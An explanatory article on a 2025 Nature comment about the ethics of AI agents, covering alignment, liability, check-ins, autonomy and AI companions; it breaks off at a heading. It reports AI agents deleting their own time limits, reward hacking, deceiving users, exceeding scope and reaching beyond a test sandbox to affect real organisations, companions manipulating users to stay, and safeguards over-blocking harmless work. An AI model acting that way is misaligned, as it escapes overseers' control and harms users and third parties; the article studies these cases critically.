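# "We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents": the 2025 Nature comment by Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans

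## From the 2024 report on AI assistants to the August 2025 comment

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* is a three-page opinion article by Iason Gabriel, Geoff Keeling, Arianna Manzini and James Evans, published in *Nature* on 7 August 2025. It is about AI agents, which are systems that perceive an environment and act on it in a goal-directed and autonomous way. Examples include a program that compares prices online and completes the purchase for its user, and a robot that opens doors without instructions for each step. The four authors argue that the spread of such systems raises new questions about safety, people's relationships with machines, and what happens when many agents interact. They want scientists, engineers and policymakers to address those questions now, while companies are still designing the agents and the infrastructure around them.

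The article appears on pages 38–40 of Nature's volume 644, and a preprint followed in September 2025. A library record classifies it as "Editorial Material", while Keeling's personal web page lists it as a "Paper in Nature". The library's label is more informative, because the article has seven references, a few examples, and no experiment, survey or dataset of its own. Evidence for or against its claims has to come from other work.

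Gabriel and Manzini work in London at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Keeling belongs to another Google group, Paradigms of Intelligence. Evans, a sociologist, is visiting faculty in that group and a professor at the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. All four therefore have posts at Google, which builds agents itself. They name two firms as already selling agents, Salesforce and Nvidia, and none of their examples of agents going wrong is a Google product.

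Gabriel leads a group at DeepMind called HEART, the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team. In his role there, Matija Franklin tries to anticipate the effects of advanced AI on society and to guide the design of agents, according to *Matija Franklin*, his profile on the site of MATS, an AI-safety training programme. The group was still called HEART in March 2026, going by Japanese Wikipedia's entry on Gabriel, *イアソン・ガブリエル* (2026).

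### The 2024 report and its four parties

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) had already covered most of the comment's ideas. Google DeepMind and Google Research published the report in April 2024. It has 57 authors, a few of them from universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Delft, and twenty chapters that fill some 200 pages before the bibliography. Its topics include safety, misuse, manipulation, trust, privacy, jobs and carbon emissions. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics", by which they mean that they use the best evidence about existing technology to try to foresee the harms of assistants that are still partly hypothetical. They also concede that experts wrote nearly all of the report, and that experiments and the views of ordinary users would probably expose blind spots.

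They define an AI assistant more narrowly than an agent. An assistant is an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Because the definition refers to function, a program that sends an email its user did not want is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one, since its developers meant it to do what the user expects. A definition that required it to act as its user expects would exclude it. "On a user's behalf" adds a limit that Gabriel and colleagues call "bounded autonomy". The assistant may choose its own steps toward the user's goal, but it should not set goals for itself.

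In 2024, developers often aligned assistants with people's preferences, which they inferred from clicks or from ratings of a model's answers. Gabriel and colleagues thought this was inadequate, because people click on things that do them no good, and a system that fully satisfies its user can still harm everyone else. They therefore described alignment as a "tetradic" relation among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. They included the developer because it has its own interests. For instance, a company's need for revenue can lead it to make a product that keeps people hooked.

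From this map they derive eight ways for an assistant to be misaligned:

- **The agent gains, at the expense of the user or of society.** An assistant might manipulate its user to serve its own goals, or spread misinformation in the course of doing so.
- **The user gains at society's expense.** Someone might use an assistant to dominate other people.
- **The developer gains, at the expense of the user or of society.** A company might steer its users toward its own ends, or profit from a product that exposes everyone else to undue risk.
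- **Society gains at the user's expense.** An assistant might restrict its user's freedom too far in the name of national security.
- **Nobody gains, and the user or society loses.** An assistant might simply break and hurt its user, or treat some groups unfairly without profit to anyone.

There are twelve ways to favour one of the four parties over another, but the list includes only six. Gabriel and colleagues explain two of the omissions. Strong privacy protection may benefit users and deprive the developer of useful data, but that is a business failing rather than misalignment. And a user who redirects an assistant to a different, harmless purpose wrongs nobody, provided the assistant has no moral standing. The list also omits agents that gain at their developer's expense. That gap is more noticeable now because the comment warns of something close to it, agents that deceive the programmers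 running experiments with them.

Favouring one party counts as misalignment only when the assistant does so "disproportionately". Without that word, the account would condemn nearly everything, including an assistant that refuses to help its user stalk a former partner. That assistant puts other people ahead of the user, but nobody would call it misaligned. The difficulty is deciding what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues offer no formula for this and refer it to principles (laws, norms, ethical standards) that a society reaches through fair deliberation and actively endorses.

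Their reason is that developers, who already train models on written principles, tend to choose those principles in private, from a mixture of company policies, legal texts and human rights documents. Feedback from the people who rate a model's answers during training helps only to a limited extent, because the raters may be quite unlike the eventual users and pooling their votes drowns out minority views. A public procedure would at least give the balance some legitimacy, but the 2024 report could cite only early efforts to gather the public's values, such as those of the Collective Intelligence Project. Until a society has endorsed such principles, whoever trains the model decides what is disproportionate, and that is usually the developer, one of the four parties with a claim at stake.

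### From assistants to agents of every kind

A year after the report, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, April 2025) widened the subject from assistants to agents in general. It drops the natural-language interface and the user's expectations from the definition, and defines an agent as a system that pursues goals in "multiple domains" with little outside control, through actions of growing complexity and consequence. Because many systems fit that description to some extent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score each one from 0 to 5 on four scales.

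Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its levels follow those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Goal complexity ranges from a single aim that the system pursues directly to goals that it must break into many competing subgoals. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can handle. Efficacy is a system's power to change its surroundings, and it depends on how strongly the system can affect them and how much they matter. A simulated world matters least, then a "mediated" one, where people must act on the system's output before anything happens, and the physical world matters most. A system with slight influence over physical things therefore scores 3, the same as one with moderate influence that works through people.

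Two of their four worked examples are ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, and a Waymo driverless car. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy, because a person has to start each task and check the result, and 2 for efficacy, because it affects the world only through its readers. It gets 3 for both goal complexity and generality. The Waymo car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, because it drives itself in traffic while trading off safety, speed and comfort. It gets only 2 for generality, because all it does is drive. A single ranking from "less" to "more" of an agent would hide the fact that the car is much more autonomous than the chatbot but also more specialised.

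Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system scored at level 1 for autonomy may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They assign the scores by judgement, however, and say that consistent measurement still needs work.

A revised version came out in Nature on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), it keeps the same four example systems, which were old by then, and defines agents as acting across "one or more" domains. This change is sensible because a car that only drives would arguably not have been an agent under the earlier wording, "multiple domains".

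### What the comment kept and what it left out

The comment neither cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper nor uses its scales, but it makes the same move from assistants to agents at large. Set beside the 2024 report, it looks like this:

| Topic | 2024 report | 2025 comment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Assistants that converse in natural language | Agents in general, including robots |
| Alignment | Four parties, eight ways to fail | The same parties, in one sentence |
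| Relationships with users | A chapter of their own | One of the main themes |
| Evaluation | A chapter on what tests of models alone miss | The first of three recommendations |
| Many agents together | A chapter on cooperation | Shared standards, and agents that monitor other agents |
| Agents that alter their own environment | Part of a wider discussion of badly specified goals | A prominent worry, with a real example |
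| Access; environmental impact | A chapter each | Absent |
| Economics | A chapter on jobs, productivity and inequality | Little more than one forecast of annual gains |

The comment defines an agent in almost the same words that Gabriel and colleagues had used for the "agent" part of "assistant" in the 2024 report, and both texts credit Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. The comment omits the rest of the definition of an assistant, so a robot arm now qualifies. The omitted text includes the clause about acting on a user's behalf, which had built bounded autonomy into the definition, so safeguards now have to provide that limit.

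One addition in the comment is the case of an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. The preprint reporting that behaviour dates from August 2024, four months after the report.

The Nature comment is only three pages long, so its omissions don't show that Gabriel and colleagues changed their minds. But it leaves out most of the harms that people who never use an agent might bear. When Gabriel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that assistants must not pass harms on to society, they referred the reader to chapters on misinformation, economic impact and the environment. Those are largely the chapters with no counterpart in the comment, though it still says that agents should respect "societal norms". Its economic forecast, from the consultancy McKinsey, is of a gain of US$2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year from generative AI once agents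 are in wide use.

### How new is the ethics?

The comment uses the phrase "new ethics" only in its title. Its stated aim is more modest, "greater engagement" with what agents will bring. It proposes duties and safeguards, but no new account of what makes an action right or wrong. Under these proposals, developers should be open about how long a companion product will last and accept a duty of care toward people who grow attached to it. Agents should keep logs and check with their users before high-stakes decisions. As a starting rule, an agent should do nothing that the law forbids its user to do.

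The underlying values are familiar. The 2024 report's principles for relationships with AI start from what makes relationships between people good, and the authors then ask what changes when one side is a machine. They come closest to arguing that inherited ethics falls short in a passage on method, where they quote the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas held that technology had extended the reach of human action so far that knowing its consequences became "a prime duty". Gabriel and colleagues conclude that ethicists have to work ahead of the technology, because by the time the effects are certain it will probably be too late to intervene. This conclusion concerns when ethicists should do their work and doesn't change the values in the report.

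The developer's place in the relationship is probably the best candidate for something new. Unlike a human friend, an AI companion has a developer, who can alter or withdraw it and may want things from the user that the user does not want to give. The comment makes this point well, though the four-party account already contained it. This too has precedents, such as the financial adviser on a bank's payroll. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to the law of agency, which has long governed people who act for others, with its duties of loyalty and rules on disclosure. "New norms" would have been a more accurate title than "new ethics". The article does not deliver a new ethics, and it does not need one, since its proposals can be right or wrong without any new theory behind them.

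### The trouble with the word "agent"

Other scholars object to the second half of the title, "a world of AI agents." In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick criticize works that treat agency as a thing an AI system has in larger or smaller amounts, and they cite the 2024 report as one of them. On their view, agency is a status that people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, and the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They draw on anthropologists' studies of languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark who counts as the active party in an event. They also cite a study in which some people who had talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. If they are right, talk of "increasingly agentic" models partly describes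 a change in how people see the models. That talk is also convenient for the makers, because a company that has persuaded the public that its product acts for itself can blame the product when it does harm.

The charge fits the 2024 report only in part. Gabriel and colleagues say outright that assistants are not agents "in the same way" as humans, and they don't claim that assistants have beliefs or desires. Their definition by function also ties every assistant to what its developers intended, which makes it harder to excuse developers. In the comment, the first risk they raise is that people need to know who is responsible for agents, and they cite a ruling that held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise of a discount. Yet in the same passage they write that the chatbot "mistakenly decided" to offer the discount, which is the sort of phrasing that worries Timaite and Castelle.

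Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales are more open to criticism because they are meant to grade agency. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". But most of what the scales track, such as whether a person must approve each step or whether the system can move physical objects, is a fact about a system's design and permissions, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could drop the word "agency" and keep nearly all of it.

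A firm could exploit the word "agency" to avoid blame under any theory of what agency is. Timaite and Castelle predict that companies "may in the near future seek to avoid blame" this way. Some researchers who use the vocabulary have started to qualify it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a more useful answer by treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. Under that description, a company that pleads that its agent acted autonomously also admits that someone decided to allow the agent that autonomy.

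## Alignment: what agents should do, and who answers for their mistakes

The comment starts with a worry older than AI agents, that a machine may do what someone asked for and not what they wanted. Gabriel and colleagues give three cases that go wrong for different reasons, so a fix for one may not work for the others.

The best-known example is a program that learned to play Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. It scored more by repeatedly crashing into point-scoring objects than it could by finishing the race. In one sense the program worked correctly, because it maximised the score, as its designers had instructed. But they had used the score as a stand-in for racing well, and it was a poor one, so they needed a better-specified goal.

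In the next example, a hypothetical lawyer asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team. The goal was fine. A human colleague would have known who should see the brief, but the assistant lacked that context. The lawyer could have written a fuller instruction, though not one that included everything a colleague knows.

In the last case, which Chris Lu and colleagues reported in 2024, an AI research assistant tried to delete its own time limit. This is more worrying than the case of the boat program, which exploited the rules of its game but could not change them. The research assistant could edit code, and its time limit was written in code, as permission checks and activity logs usually are. The attempt is not evidence of the deception that the comment also warns of, since an agent can try to remove a limit without hiding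 what it is doing.

### What the Air Canada tribunal decided

The comment relies on a ruling against Air Canada to address who pays when an agent makes a mistake. It says the ruling held the airline to its chatbot's promise, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on a different ground.

Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. In November 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer also linked to a page where the airline said it accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund.

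The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so Moffatt received roughly the refund the chatbot had described.

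The legal ground could matter a good deal in future cases. A company must keep a binding promise however careful it was, but it can answer a negligence claim by arguing that it took reasonable care, perhaps by testing its chatbot thoroughly. Air Canada mainly argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another.

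Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, chatbots included. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot. So at least one company has already tried and failed to use the excuse that Timaite and Castelle expect from AI firms.

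The ruling is a weak basis for law on AI agents, though. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a legal commentary, describes it as an "incremental development" of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an AI agent might move its user to the wrong phone contract. In that case, the phone company may have done nothing wrong, the user never approved the contract, and the developer will probably point to its terms of service. The Air Canada ruling gives little help in deciding which of them is responsible.

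### When should an agent ask?

In the comment's example of what assistants may soon do, someone asks for a better deal on a phone contract. The assistant retrieves a list of contracts, selects one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges for the cancellation fees to come out of the user's bank account. It has to ask enough questions to avoid costly mistakes, but not so many that the user might as well do the job alone.

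Some made-up numbers help here. Say the assistant gets each of the five steps right 98% of the time, and that the errors are independent. All five then succeed with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so roughly one switch in ten goes wrong somewhere. Say also that a wrong switch costs the user £200 and an interruption costs £2 in time and annoyance. If *p* is the chance that there is an error *and* that the user would catch it when asked, then asking pays when

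*p* × £200 > £2, that is, when *p* > 1%.

The value of asking depends as much on how often the user catches mistakes as on how often the assistant makes them. Suppose the assistant asks once, just before it authorises the switch, when the two steps so far carry a combined risk of about 4%. If the user spots half of all mistakes, the chance that the question catches one (*p*) is 2%, so asking saves £4 on average and costs £2. If the assistant instead asks after every step, each question covers only a 2% risk, so *p* falls to 1% and asking breaks even. A person who has to answer five questions may well start clicking "yes" without reading. If they catch only a quarter of the mistakes, each question costs more than it saves.

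This is a reason to reserve check-ins for high-stakes decisions, as Gabriel and colleagues recommend. When £20,000 is at stake, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the assistant should nearly always ask. It also shows why the person needs something they can check. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and drew advice from them for programmers. They recommend that teams decide beforehand which choices an agent must refer to a human, and keep each batch of agent-written code small enough to review. They point out that a coding agent settles ethical questions that look like technical details, such as how long a new feature keeps personal data. When a developer approves the whole batch, the answer may be one that nobody chose deliberately.

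The legal brief is a harder problem because that assistant did not recognize that there was anything to ask about. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would still have sent the brief. A rule tied to the type of action, such as always asking before sending a document outside the firm, would have prevented this. An assistant tuned to how much interruption the lawyer will tolerate will also ask too rarely, because much of the harm from a leak falls on the client. The four-party account of alignment is meant to capture this sort of conflict.

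Check-ins still leave many errors in place. In the phone example, about 8% of switches go wrong even with one question before the switch, mostly in later steps. Gabriel and colleagues therefore also want action logs and ways for people to get redress. People can use a log to see whether the assistant chose badly or the old provider failed to cancel, and redress settles who bears the £200. Cheong and colleagues would also have teams record who approved what. That is sensible, but a developer who can show that the user clicked "approve" can use the check-in to pass the loss to the person least able to judge the risk.

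### The technical remedies

The comment also recommends that developers get better at telling agents what they want, chiefly through preference-based fine-tuning. In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*, where the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Developers then adjust the main model so its answers score higher. Gabriel and colleagues call this "promising", which understates how established the method was. Developers already relied on people's preferences in 2024, when three of the same authors criticised them for it. By 2026 it was the most mature of the comment's remedies and the least likely to add much that was new.

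It is also hard to reconcile with Gabriel and colleagues' later warning against "short-term, potentially sycophantic, preference satisfaction". A rater's choice between two answers is a short-term preference. If raters enjoy flattery, the scoring model learns to reward it, and the main model learns to flatter. When the system is an agent, raters may also see only its final report and not the steps behind it, in which case a confident account of half-finished work can score higher than an honest one.

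Developers could ease this by collecting different feedback. They could ask users a month later whether the new phone contract was any good, show raters the action log, or ask the people an action affected as well as the person who ordered it. Such feedback is compatible with the comment's reference to behaviour that people "consistently" endorse. But it is slower and more expensive to collect than a comparison of two answers, and the comment doesn't discuss this drawback.

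Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers look for the components that drive a behaviour, then alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. Gabriel and colleagues hope this could expose deception in real time and let developers neutralise the "bad circuits" responsible. The title of the paper they cite, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggests that this was far off in 2025, and it still looks some way off. When the AI company Anthropic investigated a serious incident with one of its models in 2026, two of the five chapters in its account went through transcripts of what the model had written and done. This review after the event was closer to reading the action log than to examining the model's internal workings.

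Automatic aborts, which halt an agent partway through a harmful sequence of actions, resemble safeguards already in commercial use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Such safeguards can raise false alarms. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its protection is just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work. These safeguards also look for dangerous subjects, so they would not stop an agent from sending a brief to the wrong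 inbox.

### Agents that overstepped in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI saw high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond the request without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The Nature comment had raised deception only as something agents "could" do. Jain's statement gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how far short the model fell. But if an agent's account of its own work can be unreliable, the software around it has to record what the agent does.

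The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

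Later versions seem to have kept to their limits better. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 less often reached outside its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment set aside for it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and says these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. But Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

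That rate is not comparable with the 9 runs in 43, because a hacking exercise requires a model to break into things and most everyday requests do not. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean a thousand unwanted actions in ten million outputs. Still, Anthropic's finding about motive fits the comment's diagnosis rather well, since the research assistant with the time limit was also trying to get its job done.

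### The legal floor

Gabriel and colleagues also propose, as "a plausible starting point", that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. This rule does not depend on any particular technique, and it is hard to object to as a minimum. For example, a landlord's software should not turn tenants away because of their religion if the landlord may not do so.

But the rule would not cover most of the comment's own examples. An agent that fails to finish a boat race in a computer game breaks no law, and neither does a researcher who deletes a time limit from their own script. Only leaking the brief might be unlawful, if the lawyer owed the client confidentiality. Many other harmful acts are also legal, such as persuading a lonely relative to sign a bad but valid contract.

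Scale is another gap, because legislators wrote many laws assuming that people act slowly. Someone who books tables at two restaurants and cancels one is a minor nuisance. If a million assistants each hold ten tables while their users decide, fully booked restaurants will sit half empty. Comparing one agent with one user will not reveal this problem, and every booking will have been lawful.

The comment's medical example is a bigger problem for the proposed rule than Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, an anxious user describes worrying symptoms. Gabriel and colleagues think the assistant may offer general health resources, but that suggesting a diagnosis or treatment could do harm, because it lacks the subtle signals available to a clinician. They present this as a case where the law is silent or ambiguous, but many countries restrict who may practise medicine. Those laws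 apply to the person giving the advice, while the proposed rule depends on what the person receiving it may lawfully do. Users may lawfully diagnose themselves, so the rule lets the assistant diagnose them. It would work better if it compared the agent with a human in the same role, here an unlicensed person giving medical advice.

Even then, the law would not settle what a good answer is. Someone with crushing chest pain needs personal advice to call an ambulance, and an assistant that cautiously offered only general resources could harm them. Gabriel and colleagues concede that such trade-offs need updated regulation, drawn up with users and ethicists as well as developers.

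The rule applies most clearly when the user is a criminal. The comment warns of large-scale cyberattacks, phishing, and scams that use deepfake video or cloned voices, and under the rule an agent should refuse to help with any of them. But the rule restrains only agents whose makers build it in and whose users cannot remove it, so potential victims still need their own defences. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had found growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, though systematic data on AI-assisted scams and fraud remained limited. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that state-associated groups were among the attackers.

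### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

All of this assumes that developers will keep building more autonomous agents and should make them safer. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reject part of that assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort systems into five levels by how much control passes from people to software. At the first level, a model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks which tools to use; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

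Mitchell and colleagues then examine how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety, accuracy and efficiency. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can take on more kinds of task. But the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as well. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent writes its own code and can open breaches that nobody foresaw. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America and only human cross-checking revealed the error.

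Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a judgement based on reading research papers, news and product marketing, not a measurement. It is also unclear how much they would forbid. Their table puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents, but their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". On the broad definition, "no clear benefit" is hard to defend in 2026. Anthropic, an interested party, says its latest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

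Mitchell and colleagues have a much stronger case under the narrow definition, and the comment's research assistant is a good example of what they fear. Gabriel and colleagues could reply that the limits can be kept where the agent can't edit them. A coding agent can write whatever it likes inside a sealed environment while a separate system controls what gets out. Mitchell and colleagues similarly call for reliable overrides and ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits. In the missile example, the stakes are so high and a human check is so easy that the check-in calculation leads to the same answer as theirs, which is that the agent should always ask.

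People still disagree about what developers should do before anyone can verify that the limits hold. The comment proposes gradual release, in which developers start with trusted testers, watch what goes wrong and widen access as they learn. GPT-6.1 Astra lends this some support, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model. The Mythos 5 incident counts against it, because the people and organisations affected were not part of the test. Gradual release works when early failures are small and reversible. Developers can't assume they will be for agents that can get out of their test environment, so the case for holding those agents back is strong.

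## Relationships with agents and the user's well-being

An agent can be bad for its user even if it obeys the law, stays inside its sandbox and does exactly what the user asks. A companion chatbot that talks with a lonely person for five hours every night may do all three. The four-party account of alignment covers such cases in principle, since a developer can profit at the user's expense, but it doesn't describe what a decent relationship between a person and an agent would look like. Gabriel and colleagues addressed that question in the 2024 report's chapters on well-being and "appropriate relationships". "Well-being" here means the user's, and in the report they assumed that such assistants have no moral standing.

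Philosophers have three main theories of well-being, and the choice between them matters for design. Suppose someone cancels dinner with friends and enjoys an evening with an AI companion instead. Hedonists equate well-being with pleasure minus pain, so they would say the evening went well. Desire theorists ask whether the person got what they wanted, perhaps on reflection and not just at the time. Objective-list theorists think close relationships are good for people whether or not they care about them, so they would say the person missed something good. Gabriel and colleagues ask developers to state openly which conception they are using, but don't endorse one themselves. They also don't settle whether an assistant should improve its user's well-being or merely avoid damaging it.

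The chapter on relationships is just as restrained and sets only minimum requirements. It counts a relationship as appropriate if it is not inappropriate, because users can reasonably disagree about whether they want an assistant to be, for example, a brisk secretary or a confidant.

To find that minimum, Gabriel and colleagues start from four things that matter in human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. The benefit requirement is deliberately weak. A friendship doesn't have to be beneficial every week, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. They admit that the analogy with friendship is limited, since an assistant probably can't offer reciprocity or mutual empathy. The same six people wrote this chapter and *The Code That Binds Us*, a 2024 conference paper that the Nature comment cites for its own principles.

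### A target that moves

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that over a long relationship, an AI influences both what its user wants and how the user judges the result. They argue that this undermines the usual approach, in which developers treat users' preferences as fixed, find out what people want, train the system to provide it, and ask people whether it did. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other.

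Suppose that in January a woman who has just moved to a new city wants to chat with an AI companion for twenty minutes in the evenings, and hopes to make friends. By June she wants two hours a night with it and has stopped looking for friends. She would now give the companion top marks, even though it failed her by the standards she had in January. Measuring her June preferences more accurately won't help, because someone still has to decide whether to judge the companion by those or by her January ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest judging a relationship by three psychological needs, which are competence, autonomy and connection with other people, though they have no formula for making this decision.

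They also describe one way the drift could become systematic. In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, as the boat in Coast Runners did. In *social reward hacking*, an AI uses social and emotional cues to shape what its user wants and perceives. This earns it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. For example, a companion trained to prolong conversations might learn that saying "I'll be lonely without you" stops people from logging off. Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, has even tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

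All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Flattery can result from ordinary preference-based fine-tuning, and the user may be happy with it throughout. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither side intends it, because people know how to look for deliberate scams.

### Four demands on a companion

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* also predicts that agents will deepen these attachments. A companion that remembers months or years of conversation gives its user a sense of shared history. If it can also act, it could buy a birthday present, or "be present" at a graduation through the user's smart glasses. Developers can strengthen the effect with lifelike avatars, human-sounding voices and terms of endearment. An assistant in constant use also influences what information and opportunities reach its user, so lonely people are not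 the only ones affected.

Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans argue that a relationship with an agent should benefit the user, respect their autonomy, show care and support their long-term flourishing. Each of these requirements affects how agents should be designed.

Ratings and time spent are not enough to show whether a companion *benefits* its users, so a developer also has to check how users are doing months later. *Autonomy* requires that users control how deep and intense the interaction gets, and that the agent avoid behaviour that fosters excessive dependence. A setting for how personal the agent should be and a ban on lines like "I missed you" would both help. Gabriel and colleagues also argued in 2024 that one click on the terms of service is weak consent, since nobody can foresee on the first day how a long relationship will change them. An agent may therefore need to ask for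 consent again later.

*Care* means attending to a user's needs over time, and it applies to the company as well as the software. In the 2024 report, care includes staying out of sensitive fields, such as mental health, unless the company has or can bring in the expertise.

*Flourishing* is the most ambitious demand. The comment calls for agents to be "a complement to, not a surrogate for, human relationships", which is more than a minimum requirement. Someone who is housebound, or who finds people exhausting, might knowingly choose a surrogate. The 2024 chapter had kept to a minimum because users can reasonably disagree about such choices, and it treated personal growth as something an assistant should make possible for people who want it. A narrower rule, that an agent must not interfere with its user's other relationships, would be easier to defend.

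### The company behind the companion

In February 2023, the company Luka showed how much power a developer has over a companion when it updated its Replika chatbot to block erotic role play and changed the underlying language model. Users found that companions they had known for months or years had become "cold" and "distant", as Lange (2026) recounts in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. One user compared the change to a lobotomy.

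The comment also discusses Ted Chiang's 2010 story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, about childlike AI agents and the people who raise them. When the company behind the agents ends support, their caregivers scramble to preserve them, often making great personal sacrifices. The comment uses the story to introduce duties of care and of openness about how long a companion will last. It adds that developers should be clear about their terms of service and let users take their data elsewhere.

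These duties are sensible, but they would have only partly helped Replika's users. Clear terms would have warned them that the companion could change. Data portability would have let them keep their conversations but not the companion itself, since another company's model would respond differently to the same conversation log.

The duty of care is also harder to apply here than the comment suggests. In the same month as the update, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the authority cited the lack of age checks and the risk of replies unsuitable for children. Protecting children was a reason to restrict Replika, but a sudden change risked harming adults who were attached to it. Advance notice and proper age checks would have served both groups better.

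The law has so far concentrated on more immediate dangers. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Companies must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law overlaps with the comment's call for care, but as signed it does not require companies to say how long a companion will last, give notice before changing its personality, or let users move their data, so it would have done little for an adult who lost a Replika companion in 2023.

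### The power to rewrite a companion

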